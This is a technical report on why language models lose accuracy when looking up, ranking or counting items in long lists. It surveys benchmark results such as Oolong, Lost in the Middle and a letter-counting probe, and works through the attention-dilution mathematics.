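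The variety of sentences probably matters as well. When the data had seven relationships and a few templates for each, T5 could learn to recognise every kind of irrelevant sentence. The sentences in WikiNLDB are less predictable and often mention more than the relevant fact. In a manual check of 50, eight contained extra information that matched none of the recorded relationships.

Another possible cause is training without distractors. *Neural Databases* tests this on one component of the modular system, a T5 model that reads a few facts at a time. When Thorne and colleagues trained it on relevant facts only, its accuracy fell from 98.60% to 70.35% once they added irrelevant facts at test time. When they mixed one to three random facts into two thirds of the training examples, accuracy was 98.52%. The T5 that read all 50 facts was trained on whole databases, so its training included distractors.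 A loss of about 20 points would be unsurprising if the 2021 models were trained on relevant facts alone, but the description of the experiment doesn't make clear how they were trained for the whole-database test.

The question types also differ, since the 2020 finding that distractors do little harm rests mainly on lookups and joins, while the 2021 averages include counts, sets and extremes. Thorne and colleagues did not break the whole-database scores down by question type, so T5 may have held up on WikiNLDB's simpler questions. Differences in the sentences are a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than differences in training, because the sentences certainly differed and the training only may have. However, no experiment has changed one of these factors at a time.

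### One relevant item among hundreds

Neither study reports whether the relevant fact's position in the list matters. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of position, mostly on decoder-only models of that time. In its first test, a model received a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the closest matches to the question that a search system found among passages without the answer.

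The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (in the version that could read 16,000 tokens) with the answer in different places.

| Passages | Answer in the first passage (%) | Answer in the worst position tested (%) | Answer in the last passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 50.5 | 63.7 |

Going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the answer came first and by 10.5 points in the worst position, which was in the middle. When the answer came last, the extra passages did not lower accuracy. With no passages, the model scored 56.0% from memory, which was higher than its score with 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle. An average over positions would hide most of these differences.

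The second test is closer to an item list. The input held 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Every distractor had the same format as the target, as in a product catalogue. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% with 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens) when the target pair was in the worst position.

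Liu and colleagues then put the question both before and after the pairs, and the same model answered every question correctly with 300 pairs. When the question comes first, the vectors for the pairs can depend on it. This change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer takes more than matching identical strings.

An encoder can use the question wherever it appears in the input. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues ran the passage test on two encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. Flan-UL2 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. With 10 passages, which fit within that length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. With 20 and 30 passages, which exceed that length, accuracy dropped for middle positions, as it did for the decoder-only models. Liu and colleagues suggest that encoder-decoder models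 use their input better because the encoder processes each passage with later ones as context.

The evidence for an encoder-decoder advantage is thin. With 10 passages, the gap was about 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but 4 for MPT-30B-Instruct, another decoder-only model, so Flan-UL2's advantage depends on the model chosen for comparison. Flan-T5-XXL was trained on inputs of 512 tokens, and 10 passages take about 1,500, so every condition exceeded its training length. The paper also cites an experiment by Ivgi, Shaham and Berant in which encoder-decoder models did much better when the relevant paragraph was at the start of the input. The Flan-UL2 result does show a position effect that appeared once the input exceeded the training length.

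### Encoder and encoder-decoder models since 2024

Input length is no longer the obstacle it was for Thorne and colleagues. Most encoders used to stop at 512 tokens. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens and alternates layers of local attention with layers of attention over the whole input. Its developers tested it on classification and retrieval (finding relevant documents).

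Two encoders from March 2026 reach the same length. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) evaluates its model on 25 tasks. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) reports that the long-input versions generally match the short ones, with the largest gains on extractive question answering. In that task a model marks the answer within a passage, which is more like looking up an item than counting items.

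Researchers have also returned to encoder-decoder models. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both designs from scratch at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, then measured how well each predicted text longer than any in training. The decoder-only models held steady up to about 4,096 tokens, twice their training length, and then deteriorated sharply. The encoder-decoder models got worse more gradually, although they often did worse than the decoder-only models on texts shorter than 4,096 tokens.

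In the same experiments, the decoder kept attending to a subset of the input tokens that changed little from one output token to the next. This could matter for lists, because a model that has to go through fifty records would need to shift its attention from record to record. But the pattern appeared in ordinary text prediction, and fine-tuning on list questions might change it.

Google has turned existing decoder-only models into encoder-decoder models. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes the method, which starts both the encoder and the decoder from the parameters of a trained Gemma model and then continues training. The successor model, T5Gemma 2, was trained on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and Google says it can handle 128,000. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Gemma 3, the decoder-only family it came from, on RULER, a set of synthetic tests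 with long inputs. The scores here are for the largest size, which has 4 billion parameters in the encoder and 4 billion in the decoder.

| Model | Stage | RULER at 32,000 tokens | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | pre-trained | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| T5Gemma 2 4B-4B | pre-trained | 81.7 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | after instruction training | 61.3 | 46.9 |
| T5Gemma 2 4B-4B | after instruction training | 83.1 | 39.5 |

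The researchers credit the separate encoder for T5Gemma 2 scoring higher than Gemma 3 on long inputs. T5Gemma 2 has a large lead at 32,000 tokens, which is twice the training length. At 128,000 tokens, it leads by six points before instruction training and trails by seven points after it, although it still did better than Gemma 3 on a second long-input benchmark. T5Gemma 2 also has nearly twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

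RULER includes list questions among its 13 tasks, which *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) sorts into four groups, one of them aggregation. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes one aggregation task in which the model must find the ten words that appear 30 times each in a numbered list where every other word appears three times. But Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues give only the average over RULER's tasks, so T5Gemma 2 could have lost its points at 128,000 tokens on aggregation, on lookups or on both. RULER is also an easier test than it used to be, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls it largely saturated for the strongest large models.

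The closest recent test of fine-tuned models varies the number of reasoning steps, not the number of items. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) trained BERT, BART, Flan-T5 and the decoder-only Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 logic puzzles made of facts and rules. The training puzzles needed up to seven steps and the test puzzles up to eleven. Average accuracy fell from about 90% on the easiest puzzles to about 50%, no better than guessing, on the hardest. Overall, Flan-T5 scored 76%, BART 74%, Qwen3 73% and BERT 71%, so the older models did about as well as the newer, larger decoder-only model. GPT-5 solved every puzzle without fine-tuning.

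None of these evaluations fine-tunes a current encoder or encoder-decoder model on item lists and then varies the item count. Such a test is now practical. At 30 to 50 tokens per fact, ModernBERT could read more than 160 WikiNLDB facts at once. T5Gemma 2 could read all 1,000 facts in the largest databases, though only about the first 320 to 530 would fall within its training length. Google released only pre-trained versions of T5Gemma 2, so anyone running the test would have to fine-tune it first, as Thorne and colleagues did with T5.

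## Do today's large language models still lose accuracy on long lists?

Yes, but the lists that cause trouble are now much longer than five items. GPT-5 scored 86% on questions about collections of short texts when a collection took up 8,000 tokens, and 46% when it took up 128,000. Finding a single item in a long input is nearly solved for the strongest models, so the remaining loss is mostly on questions that depend on many items. The simplest such question is how many identical letters are in a row, and the median model stops giving exact answers at about 50 letters.

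### Thousands of short texts and one question

The GPT-5 scores come from *Oolong*. Bertsch and colleagues built its synthetic half from ten collections of short texts that people had already sorted into 2 to 10 categories. The collections include text messages (spam or not), news headlines (by topic) and film reviews (positive or negative). The researchers attached a date and a user ID to each text, left out its category, and joined the texts into one long input.

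The questions come in three kinds. Counting questions include how many reviews are positive and which category is most common. User questions also filter by user, for example to find which of two users wrote more spam. Timeline questions compare periods, for example whether a category was more common before a certain date than after it. All three require the model to classify every relevant text and then combine the results.

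To keep the sorting itself easy, the researchers ran two modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, on every text and discarded the texts both got wrong. This never removed more than 0.635% of a collection. They also drew the share of each category at random, so a model can't answer from general knowledge of how common spam is.

Input lengths double at each step from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length. Film reviews average 376 tokens, so an 8,000-token input holds about 20 of them and a 128,000-token input about 330. The one-line claims in another collection average 45 tokens, so inputs of those lengths hold about 170 and nearly 2,800.

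Numerical answers get partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the absolute error, which makes accuracy on long lists look somewhat worse than it is. A model that miscounts by 2% loses a quarter of the credit when the right answer is 50, but 94% when it is 500. Answers that name a category, a user or a date don't have this problem because they need an exact match at every list length.

### Scores by length

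The table gives scores in percent for some of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested.

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
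| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Of the 15 models with a score at 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 50%. Performance at short lengths does not reliably predict performance at long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as high as Gemini 3 Pro at 8,000 tokens but trailed it by 37 points at 128,000.

The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Questions include how many dice a character rolled, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. GPT-5's score fell from 58.7% on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 36.5% on three, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 64.7% to 54.1%. So the loss also occurs in natural conversation, where players interrupt each other and sometimes take back a roll.

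### Is the trouble in the sorting or in the adding up?

A model could fail on these questions because it misjudges a few texts and makes more such mistakes as the list grows. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by writing the correct category next to each text and asking the same questions, so the model only had to find the relevant lines and count them.

The labels raised the four models' scores in this test by 0.79 to 10.9 points, much less than the 39 points GPT-5 lost between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. If misjudged texts were accumulating, the labels should have helped more on longer lists, but they did not do so consistently. They also helped GPT-5 nano no more than they helped the much stronger GPT-5.

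Most of the difficulty therefore lies in identifying the relevant items and aggregating them, though the experiment does not separate those two steps. Timeline questions, which require both selecting items by date and comparing several tallies, were consistently the hardest.

### Answers that never arrive

Some of the low scores reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers cap its length. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 12% and 14% at every length, worse than guessing. Bertsch and colleagues had another model classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found that 56.3% contained no answer and 75.7% stopped mid-sentence. DeepSeek-R1 was apparently sorting the texts one by one until it reached the length limit.

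The Gemini models had the same problem on longer inputs. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro for 45%, even though that is only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's maximum input length. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of empty responses fell to 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues could not explain the drop.

At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Overall, GPT-5.2 answered about 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 about 37%. GPT-5.2's lower score therefore reflects its willingness to answer more than its ability. Missing answers explain only a small part of GPT-5's loss, because it was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

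### The models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published *Oolong* scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from models released earlier in the year. *Trained Agentic Context Management* compares GPT-5.4's scores on *Oolong*'s synthetic questions with its scores on RULER, where eight of the 13 tasks only require finding planted strings. The scores are in percent.

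| | 10K tokens | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| *Oolong* (synthetic) | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Random guessing on *Oolong* | 22.6 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 16.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored as well on RULER at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000, so it can read inputs of that length. Its *Oolong* score fell by 24 points over the same range. Each *Oolong* score is based on only 30 questions, so chance could move it by about nine points, and the rise between 80,000 and 160,000 tokens is not evidence of improvement. The overall decline matches what Bertsch and colleagues measured with 400 questions per length.

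In the newest *Oolong* result, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 synthetic questions at 128,000 tokens when it read the input directly (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *LongHarness Bench*). Because there were so few questions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The score is probably better than GPT-5's 46% and about level with Gemini 3 Pro's 62%. Tools that let the model search the text or run programs raised its score to between 70% and 86%.

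Pham and colleagues also wrote four harder tasks, three of which closely resemble the filters and joins described in earlier sections. An answer gets credit only if it is entirely correct.

| Input | Required answer | GPT-5.6 Sol, reading directly |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about 160 people | the five people who meet three to five conditions | 58% |
| 700 memos with 2,500 statements | the 15 memos that contradict the others | 44% |
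| 200 Python programs | the five pairs that behave identically | 44% |
| 320 records of past computations | the result of eight linked steps, with the records used | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the last task, which is a chain of lookups. The other three require a complete set of matches, so one missing or extra item makes the answer wrong. Weaker models mostly failed. When they read the input directly, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 10% over the four tasks and Qwen3.8-27B scored zero. These results show that such questions are hard at 100,000 tokens or more. Because Pham and colleagues kept the number of items fixed, the results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as lists grow to that length.

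Length in tokens is only part of the difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the easiest versions, but all the tested models scored much lower on the harder ones.

Late-2026 models have been tested on abilities related to long-list reasoning. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, the input holds eight passages that fit the same description, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of up to a million. The test requires only a lookup and a little counting, over at most eight items. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* leaderboard,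 which tests reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 43.9% and GPT-6 Astra has 41.7%. Those questions require medical judgement as well as combining many documents, so the scores don't show how much the number of records affects accuracy.

Today's best models usually get short tasks right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 elementary prompts, including sorting small lists and counting objects in pictures, and kept only those that at least one model on its panel had failed. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer four variants of a task correctly four times each. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so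 errors on short tasks cluster on particular prompts. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved images.

### Counting identical letters

*Oolong* requires models to sort texts, filter by user or date, and keep tallies. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested only the tally. Their prompt contains a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asks how many times "a" occurs. The model must reply with one integer and may not use tools. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, trying each length once, starting from one letter. They tested many of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements.

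They summarise each measurement by its counting capacity, the length up to which exact answers are the rule rather than the exception. The first wrong answer would be a poor marker, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead look for the cut that best splits the record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. If a model was tested at n lengths and the cut comes after the k-th, the fit at that cut is

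$$\text{fit}=r_1\ln\frac{r_1}{k}+w_1\ln\frac{w_1}{k}+r_2\ln\frac{r_2}{n-k}+w_2\ln\frac{w_2}{n-k}$$

Here $r_1$ and $w_1$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers before the cut, and $r_2$ and $w_2$ are the numbers after it. A cut qualifies only if most answers before it are right and most after it are wrong. The capacity is the $k$ with the highest fit.

Suppose a model gets 48 of the first 50 lengths right and 1 of the next 10. With a cut at 50, accuracy is 96% before the cut and 10% after it, and the log-likelihood is about −11.6. With a single accuracy for the whole record, 49 out of 60, the log-likelihood is −28.6. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it improves on the single accuracy by more than the natural logarithm of the number of lengths, which is 4.1 for 60 lengths. The improvement here is 17, so the model has a capacity of 50, provided no other cut fits better.

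The method ignores isolated errors and uses every answer, but it still depends on a single scan. When Dai and Fan repeated scans of the same model, one scan could differ from the others by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

### How soon the count breaks

Every model that reached a clear boundary failed to count accurately beyond it. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Dai and Fan were prepared to test up to 3,000 items. The median model stopped counting accurately after using 0.045% of its advertised input length.

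Median capacity rose only from 35 for models released in 2023 (four models) to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median advertised input length rose about eightyfold. A newer model can also have a lower capacity than an older one from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a capacity of about 620, compared with 109 to 158 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
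|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 36 | at least 96 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 38 |

Accuracy stays near 100% and then falls abruptly from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch that is typically a tenth of the model's capacity, or about ten letters for a model with a capacity of 100. Under the p^n formula, which assumes a small independent chance of error per item, a list would have to become about seven times longer to produce the same drop. The collapse looks more like the error threshold that Raju and Netrapalli proposed.

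Many of the wrong answers are off by one to five, some are off by exactly 50 or 100, and others are round numbers that recur whatever the true count. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond the boundary, and its last digit was usually still right. Asking it to write the number in words or in separate digits did not remove these errors, so the hundred is lost before the model writes its final answer.

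### Changing the letter or the comma

A model with a general ability to count should count equally well whatever the items are. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 versions of the sequence, which used different letters, Greek or Chinese characters, or different separators. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 when commas separated the letters but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed (351 and 349).

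The number of tokens does not explain these shifts, since tokens per item accounted for only 1% of the variation within a model across the 16 models. The choice of model still mattered far more than the choice of symbols. On a logarithmic scale, the model accounted for 77% of the variance and the symbols for 6%, while the remaining 18% came from particular combinations and from noise. The model's share depends on how different the models are. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the symbols for 30%. A capacity of 50 therefore applies to a model with a given sequence, and it could change severalfold with different punctuation.

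### Reasoning did not raise the median

Many current models can run with reasoning switched on or off, which allows a comparison with everything else unchanged. Dai and Fan found 77 models in which the switch worked, judging by the number of tokens used. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

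Reasoning hit the limit on output length in 16 of the 77 pairs, so Dai and Fan quadrupled the limit for those pairs and repeated the scans. The median change went from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still did not reach a clear boundary, so their capacity with reasoning remains unknown. Several of those ten had already gained a lot. For example, four DeepSeek models went from between 10 and 15 letters to at least 70.

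The reasoning traces help explain the lack of gain. Dai and Fan classified 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 247 of them, the model listed the letters again and counted its own list, which ran past the true end, stopped at a round number or drifted from the original. In another 140, it repeatedly checked its work until it reached the output limit.

### Why a row of identical letters is an odd list

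When a model counts the vegan yogurts in a list of products, it can write "A, one; C, two; E, three", which ties each number to a named item. If it loses its place, it can go back to C and continue. In a row of identical letters, a note such as "37 so far" cannot be matched to any particular letter. Dai and Fan argue that this is why reasoning helps so little with identical letters.

Their control experiments with three models support the argument. Each step in these tasks involved a distinct word or number. Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting capacity is 89, kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions and followed a chain of about 300 links from one word to the next. All three models always found the right entry in tables of up to 1,000 word-and-number pairs. So these models can follow long procedures as long as the text makes clear which step they are on.

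Models also eventually fail at copying the letters, which involves no arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 5 copied the sequence exactly up to 448 letters and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420, and beyond those lengths they dropped or repeated blocks. A program that asks a model to copy a long run of identical entries could therefore receive the wrong number of them with no warning.

Identical items can be easier to count than items in a mixed list. Dai and Fan also gave six open-weight models sequences in which the target letter appeared among other letters, and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at counts the same models handled easily when all the letters were identical. A list of vegan and non-vegan yogurts is also mixed, since the model has to skip some items. Counting capacity therefore probably understates what a model can do with named products when it reasons in writing.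 It probably overstates what the model can do when it answers immediately, which is consistent with the miscounted word lists in the study by Ait Hou and colleagues.

The two kinds of test also rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 can count 290 to 382 identical letters and GPT-5 only 101, but GPT-5 beat it on *Oolong* at every length up to 64,000 tokens. A model that can count more identical letters is therefore not necessarily better at answering questions about realistic lists.

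### A count that the model holds but does not report

To trace the count inside the six open-weight models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, Dai and Fan fitted a simple formula at several layers. The formula predicts the running count from a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's vector. Below the capacity, its rounded prediction in the early layers matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, the match rates were 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

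Beyond the capacity, the early layers still carried a rough signal of the count. In five of the six models, the count predicted from these layers kept rising with the true count, at a third to a half of its former rate. In all six models, the prediction from the last layer fell as the true count rose. No layer that Dai and Fan tested still held the exact number.

The model may not use this signal, even though it is readable. When the researchers changed it at the last token, the answer almost never changed. They then replaced the internal vectors of the last 8 to 12 letters with those from a sequence of a different length, leaving the text as it was, and the model often continued from the other sequence's count. It did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b, while control edits changed nothing. In these three models, at least, the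 running count is in the vectors of the most recent items, and the model has to retrieve it from there at the last token.

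## Why is it harder for attention to pick out or count items in a longer list?

The attention weights a token assigns always sum to 1, so each item added to a list takes some weight from the others. Looking up one yogurt by its flavour only requires the attention scores to grow with the logarithm of the item count, but finding the cheapest yogurt requires much sharper scores because the lowest prices in a long list are closer together. Counting is also harder because attention computes averages, and one item barely changes the average of a long list. In decoder-only models, two different lists can even end up with almost the same internal vector.

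### How extra items dilute attention

In the earlier example, the question "What does the strawberry one cost?" gave yogurt B a score of 3 and yogurts A and C a score of 1 each. B's weight was therefore e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e¹). Dividing the top and bottom by e¹ gives e² / (e² + 1 + 1), so only the gap between the scores matters, and each competing item adds 1 to the denominator. If one item's score exceeds the scores of the other n − 1 items by D, its weight is

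$$w=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n-1}$$

The table shows this weight for three gaps.

| Items | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

With fifty yogurts and the original gap of 2, B's weight is 0.13. If the other 49 cost $3.50 on average, the head returns about $3.41 for a yogurt that costs $2.80.

Solving the formula for D gives D = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)). To keep the weight at 0.9, the gap has to be 3.6 with 5 items, 6.1 with 50 and 8.4 with 500. Making the list ten times longer adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the required gap.

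A diluted signal can still give the right answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, derived the same formula for an encoder that decides whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. They set the parameters by hand so that the other digits contributed nothing to the output, which meant that dilution weakened the signal but did not reverse it. The model classified strings of up to 1,000 digits perfectly, although its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings got longer. Trained models were less reliable and could fail on strings longer than those in training.

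Some dilution of attention is unavoidable over long enough lists. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary, whether encoder or decoder-only. In such a model, attention scores stay between a fixed minimum and maximum however long the input is. If those limits are δ apart, no item's weight among n items can exceed e^δ / n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

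How soon this matters depends on δ, the spread between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average of 5.69 and a range of 2.28 to 14.78. By the formula above, a head with the average spread can give at most 0.37 of its weight to one token among 500, while a head with the widest spread can give 0.96 to one token among 100,000. So the theorem still allows a model to look up an item in any realistic list, as long as training has produced a head with a wide enough spread. This fits the near-perfect lookups among 50 facts in *Neural Databases* and among 1,000 word-and-number pairs in Dai and Fan's control tests.

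Training on short lists does little to produce such a head. With five items, a gap of 5 already puts 97% of the weight on the right item, so almost no gradient passes back through the softmax to widen the gap. Veličković and colleagues suggest this is one reason the spreads in trained models stay modest.

### Why the cheapest item is harder to find than a named one

When attention looks up an item by name, the distractors can all score far below the target, because "strawberry" and "mango" are different words. Finding the cheapest yogurt is harder, because the second-cheapest matches "cheapest" almost as well.

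Suppose n prices are drawn uniformly at random between a minimum and a maximum. By this report's own calculation, the expected gap between the two lowest prices is 1/(n + 1) of the range. The prices divide the range into n + 1 stretches, one below the lowest price, one above the highest and n − 1 between neighbours, and by symmetry each stretch has the same expected length.

Suppose an attention head scores each yogurt by its price, and the score falls by 30 from the bottom of the price range to the top. The table spaces the prices at exactly the expected gap to keep the arithmetic simple.

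| Items | Gap between the two lowest prices (range of $10) | Weight on the cheapest item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.67 | 0.99 |
| 50 | $0.20 | 0.44 |
| 500 | $0.02 | 0.06 |

To keep the weight at 0.99, the head would have to multiply its scores by 8.5 for 50 items and by 83.5 for 500. This factor grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas for a lookup it grows only logarithmically.

The dilution does less harm when the question asks for the lowest price than when it asks for the cheapest yogurt. With 500 items, the head's average price is only about 32 cents above the true minimum, because most of the weight goes to other cheap yogurts. But when the question asks which yogurt is cheapest, the head returns a blend of many yogurts' names, which does not identify any one of them.

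Veličković and colleagues tested a small network with one attention head on a similar task. Each item in a set had a priority and a class, and the network had to name the class of the highest-priority item. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Items in the set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 |
| 256 | 81.3 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 |
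| 16,384 | 12.4 |

With ten classes, a random guess would be right about 10% of the time, so the network had lost nearly all its ability at 16,384 items.

Replacing the softmax with a rule that gives all the weight to the highest score removes dilution completely, but it doesn't help when the scores are slightly wrong. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks on the same task and found that they scored some classes slightly too high and others slightly too low, with offsets of 0.2% to 0.6% of the priority range. With 16 items, the expected gap between the top two priorities is 5.9% of the range, so the offsets rarely matter and nothing in training removes them. With 4,096 items, the expected gap is 0.02%, and the offsets often decide which item scores highest. Taking the highest score gave the right answer for only 36.3% of sets of that size.

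Mohsenvand then built a layer that compares priorities directly, counts how many items rank above each one and picks the item with none above it. After training on sets of up to 16 items, it was right at least 99.95% of the time on sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten training runs. So the learned score is what fails on long lists, since a network with exact comparisons built in can find a maximum among thousands of items. The layer needs a lot of memory and compute, because it stores a vector for every pair of items and its compute grows with the cube of the item count.

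### Counting by averaging

An attention head that gives every item equal weight returns an average. If each vegan yogurt contributes 1 and every other yogurt 0, the head returns k/n for a list of n yogurts, k of them vegan. For 20 vegan yogurts out of 50, that is 0.40, and for 21 it is 0.42. The outputs for neighbouring counts differ by 1/n, so with 500 yogurts the difference is only 0.002.

Limited numerical precision can hide small differences between values. Many models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 (about 0.004) apart, so 300/500 and 301/500 round to the same value. A model can get around this by spreading a count over many entries of a vector, but it then has to learn a more complicated way to store the count.

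The length of the list also can't be recovered from the average alone, since 3 out of 5 and 30 out of 50 both give 0.6. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a transformer without positional encodings would return the same output for a list and for the same list written twice. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) shows the same for models with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. Real models have positional encodings and can recover the length, but they must then combine it with the average.

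Yehudai and colleagues analysed how a transformer could answer a question such as "How many times does 'a' appear?" They describe two methods.

- **A histogram.** The model gives each kind of item its own entry in the vector, so the average over the list holds the share of every kind at once. This works exactly if the vectors have more entries than there are kinds of item. With fewer, the vectors for different kinds must overlap, and items of one kind leak into the count of another. For example, suppose the vectors have 100 entries and there are at least 200 kinds of item. In a list of 100 that contains 50 copies of one kind and 50 of another, the worst pair of kinds would give a count of at least 53.5 instead of 50. In a list ten times as long, the error would be ten times as large.
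- **Counting through the weights.** The question attends equally to every matching item, so if there are seven matches, each gets a weight of 1/7. The model then converts 1/7 into 7. This works with any number of kinds, but telling 100 matches from 101 means telling 0.0100 from 0.0099. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the feed-forward network that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the longest list. The attention scores also have to grow with log n, because otherwise the non-matching items take too much of the weight.

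For "How many are vegan?", an earlier layer can label each yogurt as vegan or not, which leaves only two kinds to count. The number of kinds matters much more for a question such as "Which flavour is the most common?", because the model has to tally every flavour at once. For such questions, Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs more capacity (entries per head times number of heads times bits of precision) as the number of kinds grows. They expect the same to hold for deeper models but have not proved it.

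Their experiments partly support the theory. They trained small two-layer transformers with 8 to 128 entries per vector and increased the number of kinds of item until accuracy fell below 80%. That threshold rose roughly in line with the vector size. They also asked Gemini 1.5 to count how often one number appeared in a list where each number appeared about ten times. Its average error grew with the variety of numbers in the list. The error was also larger than on lists of the same length with only two different numbers, so length alone doesn't explain it. Google has not published the size of Gemini's vectors, so this test can't show whether the errors begin at the threshold the theory predicts.

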